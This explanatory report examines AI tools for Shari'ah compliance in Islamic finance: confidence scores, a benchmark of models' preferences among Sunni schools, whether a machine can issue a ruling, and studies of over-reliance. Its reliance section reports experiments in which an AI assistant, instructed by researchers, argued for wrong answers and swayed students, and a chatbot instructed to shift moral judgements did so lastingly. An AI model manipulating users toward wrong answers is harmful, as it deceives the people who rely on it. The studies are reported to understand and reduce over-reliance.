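Suppose a tool scores the palm oil transaction as "70% compliant". The score could reflect uncertainty about the facts. The tool may have the rule of the customer's committee, which approves such transactions when the bank owns the oil before selling it, but not the purchase record. The 70% would then be the estimated chance that the bank bought the oil in time.

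The number could instead reflect uncertainty about how the committee will rule. For example, all the records may be in order, but the bank wants to use a new asset, such as mobile phone credit, and the committee has never ruled on it. The tool estimates a 70% chance that the committee will approve.

Or the number could be a share of opinion, meaning that 70% of qualified scholars would approve the transaction.

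An AI tool's confidence score may reflect doubt about the facts, doubt about how the customer's Shari'ah committee would rule, or the share of scholars who hold a view. Somebody should find the purchase record if the facts are in doubt, and ask the committee if its view is in doubt. A split among scholars doesn't by itself require either step, because the committee may have settled the question years ago. A single score can also combine doubts. If the tool gives an 80% chance that the facts are as described and a 90% chance that the committee would approve on those facts, and approval is impossible otherwise, the overall chance of approval is 72%. A reviewer would work faster with the two separate figures.

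Only doubt about the facts and doubt about how the board will rule can be calibrated against the board's later decisions. If a well-calibrated tool gives each of 100 transactions a 70% chance of approval before the board reviews them, the board should approve about 70.

An accurate figure for the share of scholars who approve of a transaction can still be a poor guide to whether a particular board will approve it. If exactly 70% of the world's scholars approve of organised tawarruq, a tool that reports this share for 100 such transactions is correct each time. But a committee that follows the Malaysian rules will approve all 100, and a board that follows the Fiqh Academy will reject them all. Checking the 70% figure itself would require deciding who counts as a scholar and then surveying them.

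Scholars' overall opinion is a poor guide to a committee's decision, even under generous assumptions. If a five-member committee decides by simple majority and its members are drawn at random from a pool of scholars of whom 70% approve, the chance that at least three members approve is about 84%. Real committees are less random because banks choose the members, the members discuss the case together, and a national council may already have issued a ruling that binds them.

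Developers can score forecasts against dated rulings. Securities Commission Malaysia's *Resolutions of the Shariah Advisory Council of the SC* lists decisions by the capital-market regulator's council, which is separate from the central bank's. On 16 November 2023, for instance, the council resolved that certain ways of "burning" a digital currency (permanently removing units from circulation) were permissible with full disclosure or the community's agreement.

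Forecasts are harder to score when a ruling carries conditions. In January 2020 the Shariah Advisory Council of Malaysia's central bank ruled that electronic money was permissible provided that the issuer structured it on appropriate Shari'ah contracts, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Shariah Advisory Council of Bank Negara Malaysia rules e-money permissible* (2020). A tool that had forecast "80% permissible" without mentioning contracts would have been only partly right. A forecast needs to describe the product in enough detail that the ruling on it can be a simple yes or no.

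Forecasts should also come before the ruling, because a model's training data may include older rulings. Each score needs a date too, because boards sometimes change their rules. The Securities Commission's council, for example, has removed profit before tax from a formula for measuring non-compliant business, so a forecast that was right under the old formula could be wrong under the new one.

A national council may issue too few rulings for a reliable calibration test. A bank's own committee probably sees more cases, but mostly ones that staff thought worth submitting, so good calibration on those may not extend to the cases staff didn't submit. Nobody seems to have published such a test for Islamic finance.

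### Eight hundred questions with four valid answers

When a user doesn't name a school, a model has to pick one or explain that the schools differ. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tests which school models pick, using 800 multiple-choice questions in Arabic. Each of a question's four options is the ruling of a different Sunni school, with the school's name hidden. One question asks whether a previously married woman may marry without a guardian. The Hanafi option says the marriage is valid, and the other three say in different words that it isn't.

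A model with no preference would choose each school about 25% of the time. The paper charts the results for all 26 models but discusses only some of them in the text. The last column below shows accuracy on a separate set of 3,200 questions about Islamic law that each have one correct answer.

| Model | School preference | Accuracy on other legal questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Almost even | 89.1% |
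| GPT-5.1 | Hanbali, 35.6% | 81.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Uneven, school not named in the text | 72.7% |
| Arabic-specialised models | Hanafi, 32–33% | 59.5–77.4% |

The statistics reported for these preferences appear inconsistent. Abdelaal and colleagues used chi-squared, which measures how far a set of counts is from an even split. They report that only Opus's preference, with a chi-squared of 16.06, was statistically significant after they corrected for testing 26 models. But if GPT-5.1 chose Hanbali options 35.6% of the time over 800 questions, its chi-squared must be at least 48, which is far stronger evidence of a preference. Both results can be correct only if GPT-5.1's percentage comes from fewer than about 250 answers. Until someone resolves this, the preferences are better read as rough indications than as a ranking.

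The paper suggests that the Arabic models lean Hanafi because Hanafi law predominates in the Gulf. That explanation looks doubtful, since Hanbali is the main school in both Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The wording of the options may matter more. In the question about the guardian, the three options under which the marriage is invalid are nearly equivalent, so a model's choice of school among them may reflect a small difference in phrasing.

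The test also made the models answer with a single letter, so they couldn't reply that the schools differ. A chatbot in ordinary use can give that reply, and its free-form answers might show a weaker preference or none.

More accurate models tended to spread their choices more evenly among the schools. Abdelaal and colleagues treat this as a sign of less bias. An even spread is fair across all users but doesn't help an individual much, because a Maliki customer using a perfectly even model would get the Maliki ruling only a quarter of the time. She would be better served by a model that prompts her to name her school and then gives that school's ruling correctly.

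Older models were more accurate on some schools' rulings than on others. *IslamicLegalBench* reports that, on the FiqhQA questions described earlier, GPT-4o got 56% of Hanafi rulings right and 37% of Maliki ones. The gap seems smaller in newer models, at least on multiple-choice questions. In IslamicMMLU, GPT-5 scored 82% to 84% for each of the four schools.

These results are only weak evidence about finance. The legal questions fall into eight categories, none of which is commercial contracts. The largest are prayer (34%), family law (20%) and ethics (16%), while zakat, the closest to finance, makes up 3%. A model's answers might well follow one school on prayer and another on sales, particularly because much modern writing on Islamic finance follows AAOIFI or a national regulator rather than a single school. To find out, someone would have to write a similar test using the rulings in the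 tawarruq table.

### Three ways to handle disagreement

One remedy is for the developer or the bank to choose a standard in advance, such as the Malaysian rules, and name it on every verdict. Testers then know which answers to mark as correct, and two branches should get the same verdict on the same contract. This is the natural choice for a bank, because its committee and regulator have already decided which rules apply.

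If a public chatbot applied one fixed standard, one company would be choosing for millions of people who follow different schools and have different regulators. A user might never learn that her own school disagrees with the chatbot's answer. *IslamicLegalBench* warns that data from a single source of fatwas could create a "legal monoculture" that erases the law's diversity.

Another remedy is to report each position with its source. For the palm oil transaction, the tool would show something like the middle row of the tawarruq table, with the resolution, standard or policy document behind each verdict. This is the most informative answer, and a user can check it, but the tool has more chances to be wrong because it has to state all three positions correctly. Abdelaal and colleagues found that questions comparing schools were the hardest type for the best models. A customer deciding whether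 to sign on Friday may also not know what to do with three verdicts.

The third remedy is for the AI to answer according to the school or board the user chooses. This respects her commitments and gives her one verdict. The main objection is that it lets users shop for rulings. A user who wants cash can ask for the Fiqh Academy's ruling, then AAOIFI's, then Malaysia's, and stop at the first one that permits the transaction. Jurists have long criticised people who collect the easiest ruling from each school, because someone who does this consistently is hardly constrained by the law.

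Qadi and colleagues reconstructed seven rulebooks for screening shares. An investor who chose whichever rulebook suited each share could call shares compliant in three times as many cases as one who required all seven to agree.

Combining rulings from different schools can produce something that no school accepts. A traditional example is a couple who marry without a guardian, relying on the Hanafi school, and without witnesses at the contract, relying on the Maliki school. The Hanafi school would reject the marriage because it had no witnesses, and the Maliki school would reject it because there was no guardian. Similarly, a tool that let users pick a different Shari'ah board for each clause of a contract could produce a contract that none of the boards would approve.

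Customers already choose among Shari'ah boards. Someone who opens an account at one Islamic bank instead of another has chosen its scholars, whether or not she thought about them, and a person who dislikes tawarruq can look for a bank that avoids it. Most Muslims practise taqlid, which means following a qualified scholar's ruling without assessing its proofs themselves, but they still have to decide which scholar to follow. If software hides the options, someone still has to choose, and that may be the developer.

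The reply is right that choice is unavoidable, but it doesn't cover every kind of choice. A customer who picks a bank accepts its board's refusals along with its approvals, and changing banks takes time. In an app, she could change boards in seconds after seeing a verdict she doesn't like. A developer can preserve most of the legitimate choice by asking for the school or board before showing any verdict, applying it to every question, and keeping a visible record of any change. The user could still switch because she had come to trust different scholars, but switching for the sake of one loan would no longer be effortless.

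## Can a machine's output have the authority of a ruling?

In classical Islamic legal theory, a ruling gets its authority from the qualified person who gives it, so a machine's output has no authority of its own. Most scholars who write about AI accept this. The harder questions are how much of the work a machine may do before a scholar rules, and whether every compliance judgement is a ruling.

### What the law asks of a mufti

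The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Iftā* (2006), a resolution on issuing fatwas, defines a mufti as someone who knows the rulings of Islamic law, understands the matter in question, and can derive a ruling from the sources and apply it. He must know the Qur'an, the Prophet's example, legal theory, and where scholars agree and disagree. He must also know people's customs and circumstances, and consult specialists, such as economists, when a question requires it. The academy treats issuing fatwas as a grave responsibility because the mufti explains God's law on God's behalf.

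The resolution also says that a mufti should be pious, keep confidences, take his time over difficult questions and admit what he doesn't know. Most language models would do badly at admitting ignorance, since the nine in *IslamicLegalBench* almost never declined to answer a question.

These requirements date back at least to the thirteenth century, when the Shafi'i jurist al-Nawawi wrote in the introduction to *al-Majmu'* that a mufti must be a trustworthy Muslim of sound mind who reasons correctly and is legally responsible for his own acts. He allowed the mufti to be a woman, a slave, or a mute person who can write. A machine could therefore give its answers in writing, but it would not meet the requirement of legal responsibility.

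Knowledge of books isn't enough either. *Artificial Reasoning and Islamic Law* (Omran, Hassan and Hassan, 2026) cites al-Nawawi's report of an earlier view that even a skilled legal theorist can't give fatwas without practical experience, because he may misunderstand the incident he is asked about. It also quotes the jurist al-Qarafi, who told muftis to find out the customs of a questioner's region before answering, and to apply those customs instead of their own or those in old manuals. For example, whether handing over a warehouse receipt counts as delivering the goods may depend on local trade custom.

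Al-Nawawi also reports an opinion that a qualified mufti owes compensation if someone destroys property because of his clearly wrong fatwa, but that an unqualified one owes nothing, because the questioner was at fault for asking him. Al-Nawawi had doubts about this rule, but if it treated a chatbot as an unqualified mufti, a customer who relied on its answer might have to bear the loss herself.

### Following a ruling without certainty

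Ijtihad is a qualified scholar's independent reasoning from the sources to a ruling, and its result is usually probable rather than certain. Omran and colleagues explain that jurists of the four Sunni schools divide evidence into two classes. An explicit verse or a very widely transmitted hadith gives a definite ruling. Ambiguous wording, or a hadith with few transmitters, gives only a probable one, and jurists may then use tools such as analogy or public interest.

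The prohibition of riba is definite. Whether a bank takes riba when it sells palm oil as its customer's agent is a matter of probability, so competent boards can disagree about it. According to a well-known hadith, a judge who reasons his way to the right answer earns two rewards, and one who tries and gets it wrong earns one. Because the law has never required scholars to be infallible, the fact that AI makes mistakes is a weak objection by itself.

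A lay person doesn't have to weigh the evidence. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Islamic Guidance Tools* (Imtiaz and Shafique, 2025) cites the Qur'anic instruction to "ask the people of knowledge if you do not know". But she needs some reason to believe the person she asks is qualified, such as his training, reputation or post. If two muftis disagree, jurists differ over whether she may follow either or must follow the one she thinks more learned.

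A bank's customers can look up the scholars on its Shari'ah board and ask about their teachers and their reputation for piety. A chatbot has neither, so test results are the closest substitute, but the published results provide little evidence of how well chatbots judge whole transactions.

She also has to be careful with real fatwas. The academy's 2006 resolution warns that published fatwas mostly suit only the person who asked, unless someone else's circumstances are exactly the same. This is a serious difficulty for tools that search archives. A fatwa that lets one man sell a car he is still paying for may depend on his contract having already made him the owner. A tool could quote that fatwa accurately to a customer whose contract has not made him the owner, and he could wrongly follow it.

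### The view that only an accountable person can rule

The case for reserving rulings to people applies even to accurate machines. A clerk who has watched the same judge for twenty years may predict her sentences perfectly, but the clerk's predictions have no legal force. On this view, a fatwa is also an act that someone performs and answers for. A mufti answers to God for what he says in God's name, and his colleagues can question him or stop trusting him, whereas a language model has nothing at stake. *Artificial Intelligence* (Farhan, 2025), an article on the website of Jordan's fatwa department, starts from the premise that Islamic law requires there to be scholars who issue fatwas.

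This view still allows a program to run a routine ratio screen. AAOIFI's scholars set the debt limit and a Shari'ah board adopted it, so the program only checks whether a company's debt is within the limit. If no scholar has approved the program's method, though, its "compliant" label has no scholar's authority behind it.

Suppose instead that a bank wants to sell a new kind of digital token, which gives its holder a share in a pool of leased delivery vans and unpaid murabaha instalments and can be traded on an app. Many scholars allow people to sell a debt only at face value, whereas a share in vans can sell at any price, and boards differ over how much of a mixed pool must be tangible assets before people may trade it freely. It may also be unclear whether the token makes its holder an owner of the vans. If no board has ruled on such a token, a chatbot's "permitted" isn't a ruling, even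 if every scholar later reaches the same conclusion.

One objection is that Muslims have always followed books, including books by scholars who died centuries ago and can't be questioned. The reply is that a book passes on a ruling that a person gave and is answerable for. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that accurately relays a real fatwa could pass on the authority of the scholar who issued it. If the chatbot invents the fatwa or drops a condition, it passes on no authority, and the user can't tell from its answer whether the fatwa is real and complete.

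A more awkward objection is that human accountability can be nominal. A scholar who signs forty approvals in an afternoon is responsible for all of them but may have thought about only a few. Requiring a person's approval ensures that there is someone to blame, which is useful, but not that anyone has reasoned about the case.

### The view that machines may draft and scholars decide

Muftis have long used reference books, assistants and outside experts, so a machine that finds sources and writes a first draft fits existing practice. Malaysian rules already let a Shari'ah committee delegate part of its work while remaining responsible for the decision. The academy's 2006 resolution says that most contemporary questions need a collective fatwa from a council or committee, and a committee can use a good research file.

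Omran and colleagues defend this view by comparing language models with the traditional ranks of jurist. They argue that models recall texts far better than an ordinary follower and partly imitate a theorist who classifies concepts. But in their view, models do poorly at the work of a jurist who weighs competing opinions within a school, and can't take on a mufti's responsibility for a questioner. Omran and colleagues recommend using models under supervision for retrieval, classification and preliminary analysis.

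Some of these limits look more permanent than others. The article has no experiment of its own and relies on other researchers' tests and a general account of how models work. It claims, for instance, that models don't distinguish definite from probable evidence unless a text spells out the difference. Someone could test this by asking a model to classify a few hundred verses and hadiths, and newer models might do well.

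The lack of context can also be partly fixed. Omran and colleagues point out that a user can supply her circumstances only if she knows which ones matter. A tool could prompt her for them, as a mufti would, but it would need the right questions and couldn't easily detect that she was hiding something.

They also have a good argument against leaving users to judge search results alone. A tool that lists several sources resembles a mufti who reads out the evidence and tells the questioner to pick. If it searches the open web, large, busy sites such as Islamweb will appear more often, whether or not they are more authoritative. Most customers can't correct for this as a scholar can.

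This view is impractical for ratio screens if it requires a scholar to decide every case. Reviewing all 13,614 shares in the Dow Jones Islamic Market screen once, at five minutes each, would take more than 1,100 hours. Scholars would instead have to approve the method, check a sample and decide the doubtful classifications.

An AI tool is much better suited to the token. It could collect rulings on mixed pools, sukuk and digital currencies, and draft the arguments on each side for the board. However, the drafting carries a risk. A traditional maxim holds that judging a thing depends on how one conceives it. If the draft calls the token "a digital sukuk" in its first line, the board may start by assuming that the sukuk rules apply, when that is what it has to decide. The board would need to see the actual contracts and ask for a draft arguing that those rules do not apply.

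### The view that applying a settled rule is not ruling

Many mosques display prayer times calculated by a computer, and people don't treat these times as a fatwa. Scholars settled what marks the start of each prayer, and the program works out when that happens in a given city. A zakat calculator similarly applies scholars' rules to a person's savings. If compliance work also consists of applying settled rules, a tool can do it without having any authority of its own.

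In *al-Muwafaqat*, the fourteenth-century jurist al-Shatibi treated deciding whether a known rule fits a particular case as a kind of ijtihad. He thought it could never end, because new cases keep arising, and that ordinary people have to do some of it themselves. For example, a worshipper who learns that a small extra movement doesn't spoil a prayer must judge whether his own movement was small. If people with no legal training may do this, then applying a rule doesn't always require a mufti.

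Critics can also cite the same passage, because al-Shatibi counted applying a rule as a form of ijtihad rather than a mechanical step. The worshipper is also judging his own prayer, whereas thousands of people may rely on a single app to screen shares.

The settled-rule view seems right for the plain ratio test, because a mufti would add nothing to the division. Somebody still has to classify the debts and income that go into the ratio, but a board can rule on that in advance for all companies. Each classification it settles leaves more of the screen to calculation.

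On the same view, the tool can do very little with the token. It could calculate that vans make up 40% of the pool and compare this with the minimum that the board has set for sukuk, but nobody has yet decided that this minimum applies to the token. A vendor will be tempted to present the token as an old product in digital form, because then the rule looks settled and the software can clear it.

A settled ruling can also stop applying when the facts change. In May 2025 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy passed a resolution on istishab, the presumption that an earlier ruling continues unless there is evidence of a change. According to the text in its *Academy News* (2025), only people qualified for ijtihad may apply this presumption to actual cases, after a thorough search for anything that would end it. The resolution doesn't mention software, and the jurists probably didn't have recalculating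 a ratio in mind. But if the board approves the token in January and the issuer rewrites its redemption terms in June, a tool's report of "approved" in July relies on the presumption that nothing relevant has changed, even though no qualified person has checked.

### What religious bodies permit and forbid

The academy's main statement on AI comes from the same session, held in Doha on 4–8 May 2025. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes developing and using AI permissible by default, on six conditions:

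- Its purpose, use, funding and outcomes must be lawful.
- It must bring benefit and prevent harm.
- It must not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
- It must protect information, and public and private rights and freedoms.
- It must not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation.
- Its use must be honest, properly documented and transparent.

The resolution contains no clause on fatwas, so anyone who cites it as approval for an automated mufti, or as a ban on one, is overreading it. The condition about honesty and documentation does count against a tool that invents its sources. The academy's 2006 definition of a mufti as a person seems to exclude machines, although the jurists may not have been thinking of them at the time.

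Another resolution from Doha, on Shari'ah governance, reaffirmed the academy's criteria for ijtihad and fatwa on Shari'ah boards. It also directs boards to follow the academy's resolutions and avoid products that the academy has prohibited. A tool's developer can't treat this instruction as settling which products are allowed in every country, because the academy has ruled against organised tawarruq but Malaysia's regulators permit it.

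In August 2025, Egypt's national fatwa authority, Dar al-Ifta, published the recommendations of a Cairo conference attended by delegations from more than eighty countries (*Egypt's Grand Mufti Announces the Recommendations of the 10th International Fatwa Conference*, 2025). The conference encouraged AI tools that support fatwa work, including ones that help scholars derive rulings, with specialists leading the ijtihad. It wanted muftis to train in AI as well as in Islamic law. It also called for campaigns to warn the public about seeking religious answers from AI applications that nobody reviews or evaluates, and to direct people to accredited institutions.

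That warning applies to unreviewed applications and doesn't rule out reviewed ones, but it doesn't specify who should review them or what score would be good enough. These are also a conference's recommendations. Dar al-Ifta's formal ruling is in its separate fatwa on this exact question, *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*.

Aaj TV's *Egypt’s Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026) reports that Dar al-Ifta forbade people to rely "independently or entirely" on AI to interpret the Qur'an, because of the risk of conjecture and inaccuracy. That wording suggests that a scholar could still use AI as an aid. It would be a mistake to apply the ruling to a debt ratio, which involves no interpretation of scripture.

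Egypt's Grand Mufti, who heads Dar al-Ifta, is positive about AI in general and says in Ahram Online's *Religious guidance in the age of artificial intelligence* that he aims to integrate it into the practice of issuing fatwas. Universiti Malaysia Kelantan's *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas* holds that AI must only support muftis and never take over their authoritative function. Leading Shi'i clerics in Iran have also endorsed a complementary role for AI in issuing fatwas, according to CSIS's *Chat GPMufti*.

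These positions are closest to the view that machines may draft and scholars decide. None deals specifically with financial screening, so they don't settle whether applying a fixed ratio counts as giving a fatwa. They also don't represent the views of Al-Azhar, Egypt's great centre of Sunni learning, or Indonesia's Ulema Council, which would matter a lot to banks and customers.

### If the tool were more accurate than the scholars

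Suppose that a tool's answers match a national council's later rulings in 95 of 100 cases, while the scholars in a customer's town, working alone, match them in 80. The argument for following the tool is that the law already accepts probable knowledge, and the customer wants to do what is most probably lawful. Respect for the law therefore seems to favour the tool, since the scholars are wrong four times as often.

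Some published reasons for rejecting machine muftis would no longer hold after such a result. The Arabic paper *دور تقنية (4-ChatGPT) في صناعة الفتوى* ("The role of ChatGPT-4 in producing fatwas") concludes that the model can't fill a mufti's role, mainly because its inputs are insufficient and its Arabic content is weak, both of which developers can improve. IslamOnline reports that at the Doha forum where Qatar's ministry presented Fatwa Chat, the researcher Idriss Ahmad Tijani argued that AI must "currently" remain an auxiliary tool, a qualification that may leave room for a larger role later.

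Defenders of human authority can cite the classical rules on lay followers in reply. Most Sunni jurists let a lay person follow any qualified scholar, even if a more learned one is available, so a scholar's authority does not depend on being the most accurate. Other jurists, including most Twelver Shi'i authorities today, require a lay person to follow the most learned scholar, which makes a large gap in accuracy harder to dismiss. But they too rank only people who already meet the other conditions for authority, including legal responsibility.

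The tool's score of 95 is also limited because its answers were marked against scholars' rulings. The tool can therefore show that it beats local scholars only on questions that a more authoritative body eventually answers. There is no ruling on the token yet, so the tool's answer about it can't be marked. A tool with an excellent record on murabaha and sukuk might judge the token well, or might force it into the nearest familiar category, and we couldn't tell which from its record.

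If an AI tool were proven more accurate than scholars, that should still change what scholars do. The academy already expects muftis to consult experts, and the tool's judgement would deserve at least as much weight as a good expert's. A board member who disagreed with it on a routine classification ought to give a reason, as he would if he rejected an accountant's figures. The tool would then strongly influence the ruling without being the source of its authority.

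Changing the legal status of AI probably wouldn't give its output the authority of a ruling. The Doha resolution recommends studying whether AI could have legal personality, meaning the capacity to hold rights and duties as a company does. Legal personality might settle who compensates a customer after a false clearance. But companies already have it in most countries, and nobody accepts a company's signature in place of a mufti's.

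A board could lend its authority to a tool by ruling in advance that, for example, any share that passes a specified screen is permitted. Its members would then answer for the results. Boards do something close to this when they approve a screening method. If a board did the same for a chatbot's free-form answers, its members would be responsible for rulings that none of them had read, including the five in a hundred that were wrong.

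## What happens when customers, advisers and reviewers rely on a tool too much?

In recent experiments, people accepted an AI assistant's wrong answers about as readily as its right ones, unless someone later showed them the correct answers. Few customers or reviewers of Islamic contracts get that kind of correction, so they can rely on a tool too much for years.

### Two ways to get reliance wrong

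A user can accept wrong advice or reject right advice, and researchers measure the two separately. *From Text to Trust* (2025), an experiment on AI-assisted decisions, defines over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that the user accepts, and under-reliance as the share of its right answers that the user rejects. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, credit the distinction to work on automation from 1997, which called the two failures misuse and disuse.

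Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 murabaha contracts with a tool that labels each compliant or non-compliant. The tool mislabels 20 of the contracts.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust in the tool | 5 out of 7 | 5 out of 7 |
| Labels accepted | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 4 of 20 (20%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Right labels rejected | 4 of 80 (5%) | 18 of 80 (22.5%) |
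| Correct final verdicts | 92 | 64 |

Reviewer A does better than the tool alone and Reviewer B does worse, but a survey of their trust in the tool would give the same result for both.

*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) surveyed 285 American adults, who judged advice on eight financial decisions. The style of the advice and the label showing its source varied, but the recommendation stayed the same, so the results can't show whether participants would have rejected a worse one. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct way to measure overreliance, which is to plant plausible mistakes in a model's replies and count how many reach the user's finished work.

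### When nobody reveals the right answer

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave psychology students 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. The fifth conversation tested whether students would still follow it. The instructions warned all the students that the assistant might be wrong and told them to think critically.

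In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, 95% followed the assistant that had been right so far, and 61% followed the one that had always been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 students got no such feedback, and the figures were 90% and 89%.

On the fifth question of the first experiment, students accepted 82% of the wrong answers and rejected 24% of the right ones. The students were easy to sway because these were questions they had felt unsure about.

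In the third experiment, with 420 students, the assistant argued against the correct answer that each student had given most confidently. Without feedback, it talked 38% of students out of that answer if it had been right before, and 48% if it had always been wrong, a difference that could be chance. With feedback, the figures were 67% and 21%. Feedback therefore made students less likely to be misled by a bad assistant, but more likely to be misled by one that had been right before.

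In the second experiment, the students rated the always-wrong assistant as incorrect more often than the always-right one, but they followed it just as readily.

These rates probably exaggerate ordinary over-reliance, because the assistant was trying to persuade people and was allowed to make things up. But the lack of feedback is realistic. A customer who signs an invalid murabaha contract makes the same monthly payments as one whose contract is valid, and may never learn that it was invalid. A bank's reviewers may learn of a mistake from a Shari'ah audit, but only months later.

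Some of the feedback customers do get could mislead them. Tausch and colleagues asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through a robo-adviser, a service that chooses investments by software. Telling them that a reliable agency had certified the software, or that a mathematical proof covered its behaviour, made almost no difference to their trust or the sum they invested. Learning whether the investment had succeeded changed their trust substantially. A profit is not evidence that a share was lawful to hold, so a Muslim investor could come to trust a screening app because the market rose.

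### Financial advice and legal review

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 64 participants played investors with assigned preferences and discussed companies with a language model. A financial expert had already scored how well each company suited each investor. Participants preferred the version of the model with an outgoing personality and trusted it more, even though its advice was worse. The model could also steer people towards unsuitable shares when it got their preferences wrong. A tool that was wrong about which Shari'ah board an investor follows might do the same.

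Advice can change what people do even if they follow it only partly. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products. Each employee then saw one of two portfolios, one aggressive and one cautious, which two AI models had produced from the same information. Most (81%) revised their choices, typically moving about halfway towards the advice. Overall, 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios.

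Neither portfolio was the right answer, so the 37% measures influence, not error. Moving halfway toward bad advice limits the financial damage, but it helps less when the tool wrongly clears a stock as compliant, because an investor who buys half as many shares as the tool suggested still owns shares that her Shari'ah board prohibits.

The experiment closest to Shari'ah review comes from an American court. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) asked 66 law students to check debt-collection cases against seven legal requirements. The files averaged about 55 pages. Some students worked alone, while others had an AI assistant that recommended a verdict on each requirement and quoted the passages supporting it.

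The assistant raised average accuracy from about 88% to 94% and cut review time by 26%. Students who used it caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided. This reduced accuracy by less than accepting its correct advice improved it.

The benefit varied between requirements. When a creditor had asked for more than its original claim allowed, unaided students missed 7 of 18 cases and aided students missed one. But when the papers failed to show a proper chain of ownership for the debt, both groups missed three of six. With so few cases, the ownership result is a hint at most. Shari'ah reviewers face a similar problem when they check whether a bank owned a house before reselling it.

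The students also had training, a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, whereas the court's attorneys spend about four minutes. A hurried reviewer might well catch fewer of the assistant's mistakes.

### Do explanations help?

An explanation can make bad advice more convincing, although it should also help a user reject that advice by giving her something to check. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, a one-line message naming the wrong answer without reasons persuaded 17% of the students who saw it, while a conversation persuaded 42%.

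In other experiments, explanations made little difference. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway tram from killing five others. When ChatGPT gave an argument with its advice, 70% approved of pushing if the advice was in favour, and 27% if it was against. Without the argument, the figures were 77% and 23%.

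The researchers suggest that people follow advice on a dilemma because it spares them a hard choice. Someone who badly wants a house and worries about riba may feel the same relief when a chatbot replies "permitted". But the bridge problem has no agreed answer, so this experiment can't show how often people accept wrong advice.

Choi and colleagues added a short rationale to half of their pension recommendations and detected no effect. *From Text to Trust* reports that written analysis from a language model didn't significantly change over-reliance or under-reliance.

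Explanations may reduce over-reliance when they point to evidence. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier studies in which free-form explanations increased over-reliance, while explanations that helped users verify an answer reduced it. Their assistant quotes the case file for this reason, but they didn't test a version without quotations, so their results don't show how much the quotations helped. Still, a draft that puts clause 23 of a contract beside the relevant line of the standard gives a reviewer something to check, unlike an eloquent paragraph on why riba is harmful.

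### Muslim users and Shari'ah reviewers

Research on Islamic chatbots has focused on their answers. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (Akbar, Hussain and Khan, 2026) reports that Muslims increasingly ask generative AI for rulings, but it tests the models' replies. *Implementing a Sharia Chatbot as a Consultation Medium for Questions About Islam* (2025) describes earlier projects that measured accuracy (88.8% for a chatbot on Islamic commercial law) or how much students learned. Imtiaz and Shafique attribute over-reliance to automation bias, a tendency to accept automated output uncritically, but they did no interviews or surveys.

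None of these studies measured how often Muslim customers or Shari'ah reviewers accept wrong rulings, and the percentages for students and pension savers can't be used as estimates. A believer may check a religious answer more carefully than a student checks a physics puzzle, or may defer to it sooner because it quotes scripture. Trained reviewers are probably harder to mislead on familiar contracts, since Jones and colleagues found that confident participants changed their answers less often, but they would be less protected when judging a new product.

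### The Wahed Invest case

Customers of an automated service also rely on the company that runs it. In February 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled a case against Wahed Invest, a New York robo-adviser that marketed itself as Shari'ah-compliant. A year earlier, Wahed had reported managing $147 million for 15,161 clients.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wahed Invest LLC* (2022), the company's website promised to go "the extra mile to ensure your wealth is pure". Wahed sent each client an annual purification report, but it had no written procedures for calculating the amounts in it, making sure that investments stayed compliant, or checking that it could support its Shari'ah-related marketing claims. Purification methods can give very different amounts, so a report is hard to check without a written method.

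The other violations had little to do with religion. Wahed advertised two funds that didn't exist. For about ten months it didn't rebalance clients' portfolios (restore the planned mix of investments), though it had promised to. It then put more than $13 million of clients' money into its own new fund without first disclosing its conflicts of interest.

The penalty for all the violations together was $300,000. The SEC also censured Wahed, and the company agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its procedures, including those for Shari'ah compliance. Wahed neither admitted nor denied the findings.

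The case was about governance and disclosure. The SEC did not find that any investment broke Islamic law or that the software had made a mistake, and Wahed used an outside Shari'ah firm to assess its holdings periodically. But a client who relied on the advertising was still relying on it too much, even if every share she owned was lawful, because she had no good evidence that the company's process was reliable.

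The SEC (2024) later imposed another $250,000 penalty on Wahed, this time over paid endorsements by athletes and advertisements showing hypothetical returns.

### A general answer becomes a personal ruling

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot whether she may buy a car through murabaha. It correctly answers yes, provided that the seller owns the car before selling it to her. She then signs with a dealer who will order the car only after she has signed. An accuracy test would mark the chatbot's answer correct, but she has used it to decide whether her own contract is valid, which is a different question.

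If a customer's question assumes that the dealer already owns the car, the model's answer may rest on the same assumption. All four tools in Holm's comparison correctly answered that a Hanafi ruling doesn't automatically apply to every Muslim, but Holm had asked them that directly, and a customer asking about a car may never see this warning.

She may also keep applying the answer to later purchases. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements. Their judgements shifted, and the effect was stronger two weeks later. The study was small, and ordinary chatbots don't have such instructions, but it suggests that a brief conversation can have lasting effects.

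### A reviewer approves a draft without reading its sources

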